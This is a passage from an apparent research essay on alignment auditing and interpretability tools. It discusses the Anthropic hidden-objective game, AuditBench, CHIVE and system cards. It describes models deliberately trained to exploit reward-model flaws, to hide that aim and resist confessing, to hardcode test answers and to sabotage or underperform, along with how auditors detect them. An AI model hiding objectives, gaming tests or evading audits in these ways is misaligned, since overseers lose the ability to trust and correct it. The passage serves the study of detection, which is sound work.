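It is still unclear how the number of valid explanations changes with scale, but experiments on small networks could reduce the uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the number of tasks separately. Increasing both together, and counting equivalent explanations as one, would show whether the number rises or falls overall. If it falls, large language models may have far fewer valid explanations than the XOR network did. If it rises, researchers would still have to agree on a vocabulary even if their tools were perfect.

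## Would a shared representation help auditors?

A shared vocabulary could be worth adopting even if networks have no natural units, as long as it is useful. The most important test is whether it helps with alignment audits, which systematically investigate whether a model has hidden objectives or other behaviour that its developers did not intend.

Auditors have three main sources of evidence: conversations with the model, its training data, and readings of its activations. Suppose a model keeps adding chocolate to savoury recipes. Conversations show how often it does so, the training data may contain the reason, and activation readings may show what else the model represents while it writes a recipe. The auditor has to work out whether these findings are related.

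Internal readings also come in several forms, such as lists of SAE features and written descriptions. Supporters of a shared representation expect auditors to solve more cases if all these clues come in one form. Nobody has tested this directly, but several studies have measured how much particular tools help auditors.

### The hidden-objective game

The chocolate recipes come from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a high score for any recipe that contained chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it never to admit this aim.

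Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and list the flaws. Three teams succeeded after finding a small set of training documents about the flaws, which let them read the list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The best team won after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a prompt saying it might have concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features until they found one for reward-model flaws. This seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt worked equally well.

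The SAE did have an advantage when the auditor started from a recipe. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe only finds more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes that recipe are about reward-model flaws. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

In the omelette case, SAE features did roughly what a shared representation should do, because the same features connected a conversation, a set of training documents and an intervention that changed the answer. But this is one example from one dictionary. In the game, access to the training data seems to have mattered more than the form of the evidence. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams, and notes that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what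 is wrong with it.

### Investigator agents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

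Pooling could help because the outer agent puts partial clues together, or simply because more agents make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds 13% of the time independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

An outer agent that could recognise a correct answer would therefore need only four attempts to reach about 42%. So the improvement isn't clear evidence that combining clues helps.

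The researchers found that both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, which supports using several kinds of evidence. But they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. They also report that agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

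### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. One model in each pair then had milder training against confessing, and the other had stronger training, which also used the model's earlier confessions as examples of what not to say.

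The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 investigations per model, each configuration had 16 × 56 = 896. The table gives results for nine configurations:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
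|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

(Sheshadri and colleagues gave a figure of about 37% for the chat-only agent when they announced the benchmark in March 2026.)

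Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text with no chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target model on all of them, and returns the results together. None of these methods reads activations.

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts and had the same milder training. On models with stronger training against confession, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

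The tools could still make a big difference in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded text completion, which needs no access to activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs without running an investigation. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The second test probably makes the gap look larger than it would to a real auditor, because a clue is much easier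 to recognise when you know the answer.

### Predicting the effects of edited prompts

AuditBench used behaviours that researchers had trained into models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three internal tools on behaviours that models showed without such training. The team includes developers of two of the tools, activation oracles and NLAs, so it had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

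The CHIVE pipeline looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained it, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

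Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into true-or-false claims that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. A second model, the predictor, then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one internal tool up to five times.

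This table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma (chance is 0.5):

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and for different numbers of tool calls and token positions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no gain.

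The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Access to the NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one failure, a plausible description misled the predictor. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool. At those tokens, the NLA often described Gemma as producing examples of famous streamers. The predictor using the NLA therefore predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. The predictor without the NLA was correct.

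Internal tools may detect planted behaviours more easily. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that these shifts reveal the subject. An auditor can then look for concepts unrelated to the text. In the Twitch example, by contrast, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which of many details mattered.

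### Three causes of the tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three causes of the gap, and a common representation would not help equally with all of them.

Agents often leave useful tools unused. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's response with words it would probably have generated anyway. A common format wouldn't fix this, because these tools already return ordinary text. Scaffolding helped by automating the work, so a single call returned up to 100 varied responses.

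A shared representation is more likely to help with misleading or irrelevant output. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment that they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The raw output of an SAE can also be very large. Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts, which would produce 50,000 entries if each prompt had 20 tokens. They had to filter the features before an agent could use them.

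A common representation could reduce noise by making it easier to check one tool against another. Suppose an auditor considers 1,000 possible concepts, of which 10 are relevant, and each of two tools flags 80% of the relevant concepts and 5% of the others:

| Rule | Relevant concepts flagged | Irrelevant concepts flagged | Share that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool flags it | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
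| Both tools flag it | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Agreement between two tools is useful evidence only if they make independent mistakes. If a misleading word in the prompt affects both, their agreement is weak evidence. The auditor also has to know that both results refer to the same thing. A common index would make that easier, but an agent may be able to match "AI governance" with "regulatory policy" without one.

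The remaining cause is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model hardcoded the answers to tests when a programming problem was impossible. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues say that agents sometimes fail to combine outputs in the ways needed to find the right hypothesis. A record that linked these features to suspicious code and to an intervention might have led them to a better question. But the feature labels were already in plain English, and agents made similar mistakes with Petri's summaries. When the summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, agents misread this as sycophancy.

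In CHIVE, the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. No change of format can solve this problem, because a "cause" field in a common record would usually be left empty, or a language model would be encouraged to fill it with a guess.

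A representation built from interventions or circuits might do better, because an attribution graph at least estimates how much one feature contributes to another. CHIVE didn't test this. It excluded steering and activation patching because they come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

### Weak tools or scattered tools

The main rival explanation for poor audit results is that the tools are weak, in which case connecting them better would achieve little. AuditBench and CHIVE both support this. They gave the agent one extra tool at a time, so failing to reconcile an SAE with an oracle cannot explain its poor results.

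A commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement on LessWrong was surprised that the internal tools did so badly on models trained to resist conversational attacks, since that training should have put the conversational tools at a disadvantage. Another commenter replied that the results are mainly evidence against today's internal tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what such tools could be.

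People often defend internal tools as a source of hypotheses that an auditor can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked four cases in which an NLA had helped explain strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case and both models. This suggests that a good guesser can often do without the tool once someone has noticed the behaviour. The tool may still help people notice odd behaviour in the first place.

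Fragmentation could still explain part of the weakness. In AuditBench, the SAE and logit lens read layer 50, while the oracle read layer 40 and the steering vectors modified it. Each tool therefore covered only one of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, and a concept that was clear at one layer might have been unclear at another.

There is also some evidence that tools miss different things. One of the 14 behaviours was deferring to users who are wrong, and another was withholding information that might lead someone to harm animals. Across 64 investigations of each, the agent's successes were:

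| Behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 | 41 |
| Protecting animals | 60 | 37 |
| Total | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

The totals are almost equal, but an agent that matched the better option on each behaviour would succeed in 101 of 128 cases, or 79%. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these examples because the contrast was large, so the potential gain is probably smaller elsewhere. Both options return text about conversations, so an agent could try to combine them today without a new representation of the model's internals.

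On current evidence, the disappointing results are due more to weak tools than to fragmentation. But none of these studies compared auditors using the same tools with and without a common format, so they can't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

### An experiment to isolate the format

To find out whether a common representation helps, researchers would have to give the same agent the same evidence in different forms. They could extend AuditBench with five conditions:

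| Condition | What the agent has in addition to chat |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Extra turns and tokens, to match the cost of the tools |
| Separate | An SAE, an activation oracle, steering and a search of the training data, each with its usual output |
| Linked | The same outputs, translated into records with a common index |
| Scrambled | The same records, with the links between them assigned at random |
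| Summary | The separate outputs, plus a summary by the model that wrote the records |

A linked record might show that a certain feature was active on the word "bill", that the oracle's output for the same token and layer mentioned regulation, that three training documents activated the feature strongly, and that increasing the feature's activation made the model more critical of a law. In the separate condition, the agent would have the same information but would have to connect it.

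The difference between the linked and separate conditions would measure the benefit of the format. The scrambled condition would test whether the links themselves help, since an agent might do better only because the records are tidy. The summary condition is necessary because whoever translates the outputs may solve part of the case in the process.

A fair comparison between internal tools and chat gives auditors the same budget for each. *Pando* (2026) warns that an internal tool can appear useful only because auditors who have it also get more information from the model by ordinary means. In its tests, prompting matched or beat every internal tool when the model's explanations were faithful.

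Researchers should also measure how much relevant information a tool returns separately from how well the agent does with it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) does this for 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. If the linked records contained no more relevant information than the separate outputs but led to more successes, the format would explain the improvement. If neither condition beat extra chat, the tools would probably be too weak for the format to matter.

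The experiment would be affordable by AuditBench's standards. Five conditions with 896 investigations each make 4,480, compared with 11,648 for the original 13 configurations. It might not be precise enough, though. If success rates were about 40% and every investigation were independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{896}} \approx 0.023$$

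The 95% margin would then be about 4.5 percentage points either way. In practice, investigations of the same model tend to succeed or fail together. If all 16 investigations of a model always agreed, each condition would have only 56 independent results, and the margin would be about 18 points. Comparing conditions model by model would help, but adding models would be more useful than repeating investigations.

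The set should include models without hidden behaviours. Every AuditBench model has one, and the agent gets ten guesses, so it is not penalised for nine wrong ones. In a blind test from January 2026, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage their users' work and two harmless ones, and asked which were which. A test like this would show whether linked evidence makes auditors more accurate or only more likely to suspect any model.

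Human auditors should take part as well, because it's unclear whether a common record would help agents or people more. An agent could use it to keep track of a long investigation, and people could use it because they can't read 50,000 feature entries.

### Internal tools in system cards

Developers already use several tools together in system cards, the reports they publish about how they tested a new model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the audit used at least three methods:

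- An automated monitor flagged transcripts from reinforcement learning.
- A verbaliser, made from an earlier version of the model, described activations in words.
- Emotion vectors, computed from stories about characters with particular feelings, measured and changed the model's internal state.

These methods can support one another. A monitor can find a suspicious transcript, a verbaliser can suggest what the model represented at the time, and steering can test whether that state affects behaviour. In this model, steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering with vectors for negative emotions made them less common, which few people would have guessed from the vectors' labels.

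The digest also reports that Anthropic treated repeated mentions of a concept at different positions as solid evidence. But a verbaliser can repeat the same mistake across neighbouring tokens of a text, so agreement from a different kind of tool would be stronger evidence.

System cards often rely on these tools for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic uses tools like those in CHIVE for this purpose. Discussing the implications of their negative result, Karvonen and colleagues note that cards often describe what a model believed, for example that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without the belief, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as no more than "suggestive evidence" unless an intervention supports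 them.

They also point out that most of the case studies don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. Adding that comparison would be an easy improvement. A card could list what the transcript shows, what only an internal tool shows, and what an intervention confirmed. This would be a simple shared record that wouldn't require anyone to agree on features or circuits.

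The tools may be more useful for system cards than CHIVE suggests. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and the model may represent it more distinctly. Karvonen and colleagues accept this possibility but don't find the tools' failure on simple cases encouraging.

### What outside auditors can access

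Outside auditors usually have far less access to a model than the developer's own staff, and this will matter more as outside audits become a requirement. Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, while many of the models that cause the most concern are proprietary. The methods also require specialised libraries and detailed knowledge of model internals, which many potential users lack. A common interface could help with the libraries, but it would not give auditors access to proprietary models.

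Even the best conversational tools in AuditBench need more access than an ordinary chat service provides. The chat-only agent had roughly what most commercial interfaces offer. For text completion, the developer must let auditors remove the chat format, and for user sampling, it must let them control which speaker the model writes for. Since scaffolded text completion improved the agent's success the most, an auditor with limited bargaining power might do better to ask for that access than for SAE features. However, the gain came mostly from models trained on documents and largely disappeared for transcript-trained models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which auditors without internal access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

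Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can scrutinize a model much more closely with access to its internals, and to outside information such as its training data and documentation, than through conversations alone. They want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because otherwise readers can't interpret the results. In the hidden-objective game, for example, a report of no hidden objective would have meant something quite different coming from the team without training data than from one of the other teams.

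Averi, an organisation that former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for audits, proposes four levels of assurance. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises them:

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information |

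Averi urges leading developers to seek a level 1 audit immediately and receive a level 2 audit within a year. A level 2 audit should reveal negligence, selective reporting of results, and differences between a company's stated policies and its behaviour. Only level 4 audits are meant to detect deception. Auditors at the lower levels may never examine a model's activations, so a shared representation of model internals would probably do little to help the first outside audits.

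At higher levels, a common format could allow a compromise over access. The developer could run the tools itself, perhaps through a serving-engine plug-in, and give auditors the resulting records without releasing the weights. But the auditors would depend on the developer to choose the right layers, prompts and filters. They could test the process by giving the developer a mix of harmless models and models with planted behaviours to run through the same pipeline. If the records failed to reveal the planted behaviours, the auditors would have little reason to trust a clean result for the real model.
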